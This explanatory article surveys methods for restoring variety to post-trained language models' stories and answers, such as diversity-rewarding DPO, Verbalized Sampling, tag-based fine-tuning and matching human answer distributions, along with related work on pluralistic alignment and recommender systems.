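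3. The rarest answer in the high-scoring group becomes the preferred answer, and the most common one in the low-scoring group becomes the rejected answer.
4. DPO trains the model on this pair.

In one test, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The new method's lists were 74.6 per cent more diverse than those of an ordinary DPO model but scored 6.4 per cent lower on quality. The paper's abstract describes the 74.6 per cent gain as an increase in story diversity, but the gain in actual stories was much smaller. When a standard Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, those based on the new method's lists contained 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's lists and scored about 2 per cent lower on quality.

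Rewarding rarity can also go too far. When GPT-4o invented 10,000 characters, it gave them only about 38 different occupations, while one version of the new method produced about 6,500. The second cast is far more varied but isn't necessarily more realistic, since a real town of 10,000 people has many nurses and shop assistants.

More distinct words don't guarantee less formulaic plots. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening became less varied even under training methods meant to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training amplifies preferences hidden in the data. If so, a method could produce a wider range of names and settings while the emotional arcs stay the same.

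### Asking for several answers

Verbalized Sampling requires no training. The user asks the model for, say, five stories and the probability of each. The user can also ask for unlikely stories, such as those with a probability below 10 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed Verbalized Sampling, reason that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to whatever request it receives. It therefore tells one familiar joke when asked for a joke, but gives a range when asked for a range of jokes. When they asked a model directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", all three of their examples were about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the examples were about a friend's curt email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind the turntables.

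By an automatic measure, the method produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests produced. In a test on poems, a 70-billion-parameter model after DPO kept 66.8 per cent of its base model's variety with the method, compared with 23.8 per cent with direct requests. A trained model can evidently still write varied work, even if it rarely does so when asked for a single piece.

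People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list gave nearly all the benefit, while for poems and stories, also asking for probabilities seemed to help more. On questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as or worse than asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, asking for all of them covered 93 per cent of the possible answers, compared with 78 per cent for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

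The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. More elaborate versions, which added step-by-step reasoning or several rounds of requests, improved quality in larger models. Another language model judged quality, so these results may not match readers' opinions.

### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning. They found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models wrote less varied ones. Larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely, so they may also copy more of its narrow range of subjects.

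One solution separates the choice of subject from the writing. Before the base model is trained, another model tags each passage in the training data with features such as its topic, location and characters. The base model learns to write the tags and then the passage. Each fine-tuning example contains a request, the tags for a good answer and the answer itself, but the training updates the model almost only on the answer. The model therefore learns to answer well while still choosing subjects as it did before. When a user asks for a story, it might first write "Baghdad" as the location, then set the story there.

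The largest base model scored 8.56 on a measure of variety in stories that begin "Once upon a time". Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 6.88, while the new method kept it at 8.30, avoiding about 85 per cent of the drop. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same, at 62.3 per cent with the new method and 62.4 per cent without it.

The main drawback is that developers have to add the tags before they train the base model. Adding them only during fine-tuning left variety close to the ordinary level. The study's largest model had only 2.5 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't test preference optimization. If raters consistently favoured stories about lighthouses, later training could presumably teach the model to choose "lighthouse" as the location, unless that training left the tags alone too.

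Broader fine-tuning data may be a cheaper option for existing models. Karouzos and colleagues found that switching to a wider mix of sources restored a median of 40 per cent of the variety OLMo had lost.

### Matching the human mix

The other methods are meant to increase variety, whereas Skobelev and colleagues, in their survey experiments, tried to match the amount of variety that people show. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four of their models stayed within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys. Training on less data could make a model's answers less varied. One model began fairly close to the human level, but early in training two of its answers to the same question matched 2.2 times as often as two people's did, though it recovered with more data.

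They also prove a limit on how far wrong a good imitation can be. If C is the probability that two answers to the same question match, then

|C for people − C for the model| ≤ √(divergence of the model from people).

A model that imitates people closely enough must be about as varied as they are. Suppose two people's answers match 30 per cent of the time, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's is 0.01. The model's match rate can differ from people's by at most the square root of the divergence, which is 0.1, so two of the model's answers must match between 20 and 40 per cent of the time.

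A system can also be too varied. Both Qwen models started out writing more varied programs than people do, and a method that always rewards unusual answers would have pushed them further from the human level.

Nobody has yet shown that training a model to match the variety of human writing works for fiction. A developer would need many stories for each prompt and would have to decide whose stories to imitate. A model trained to match Archive of Our Own would write very different stories from one trained to match the *New Yorker*. Either model would probably copy the writers' weaknesses along with their variety.

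### Three aims of pluralistic alignment

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to make AI systems serve people who want different things. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims in a 2024 paper. For the magazine whose three groups of readers each have a favourite story, they would work like this:

- **Presenting a range:** every reader sees all three favourites and picks one.
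- **Being steerable:** readers say which kind of story they want and get it.
- **Matching a distribution:** readers who don't specify anything get the three stories 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the time.

Always printing the compromise story achieves none of these. Offering a range of stories could raise every reader's rating to 9 even if the editor knew nothing about the readers, though they would need summaries to avoid reading all three.

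Verbalized Sampling mainly serves the first aim, personalization and searchable tags serve the second, and fine-tuning on human answers serves the third. In the surveys, fine-tuning also serves the second aim, because each prompt names a demographic group to imitate.

The remaining methods are harder to classify. Annotation-based training preserves the distribution of the base model's training text, which may not match what any group of readers wants. It could also make a model more steerable if users could fill in the tags themselves. Rewarding unusual answers doesn't target any particular population. It can make the answers to repeated requests more varied, but a reader who asks once still gets one story, which may be stranger than they wanted.

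### Rewarding creators for being different

A platform with many authors can encourage variety without asking any one of them to write more varied stories. Recommenders often do this by re-ranking, for example by removing items too similar to ones higher up the list. *Performative Recommendation* (Eilat and Rosenfeld, 2023) points out that this only changes which existing items people see. Re-ranking can't show readers a western if the site has only billionaire romances.

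They propose changing the scores that creators try to raise. In their model, a creator revises a work to maximize

predicted score − α × (size of the change)²,

where α sets how costly changes are. The platform trains its recommender to maximize

ranking accuracy + λ × variety among the top recommendations,

where λ sets how much variety matters. Crucially, it can calculate the variety after predicting how creators will revise their work. The reward for being different is a higher score, which creators want because it brings exposure.

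Suppose two authors write nearly identical romances and one reader follows both. The first author also has a fan who likes comedy, and the second has a fan who likes suspense. If the recommender gives comedy more weight in the first author's score and suspense more weight in the second's, their books will become less alike. The reader who follows both can then choose between different kinds of romance, and in a case like this the recommendations need not become less accurate.

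Eilat and Rosenfeld report that accounting for creators' responses can increase variety, while ignoring them can make content more alike. They tested this on artificial data and on Yelp restaurant data with simulated responses, not on real authors. Their model also assumes that creators know how to raise their scores, but authors on Kindle Unlimited see only how many pages people read.

### Variety that readers want

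Most of these studies measure how much stories differ, which doesn't show whether readers like the differences. For example, inserting a random animal into every story would improve a model's score on some measures of variety.

Some of the added variety seems to come from ignoring the request. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, trained finished models to write more like base models at certain points in a text. People rated the resulting stories more creative than the ordinary models' in 70.3 per cent of comparisons. But an AI judge scored them lower for relevance with all five models tested, in one case 4.31 out of 5 instead of 4.91.

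Chung and colleagues give an example that could support either answer. The prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a new king or heir who doubts himself. The model trained to favour unusual stories wrote about a president unable to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child whose family hunts sea spirits, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. The bear prince story is a fresh answer to the prompt, but the sea spirits story has no obvious connection to it.

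A reader who gets four stories needs only one to be good, so a useful test is whether variety improves the best story in the set. The five evaluators in Chung and colleagues' study thought the new model's set contained the best story 68 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-4o's. Against the ordinary DPO model, the figures were 50 and 34 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The evaluators chose between whole sets instead of naming a favourite story in each, so the results don't show whether different readers would have wanted different stories.
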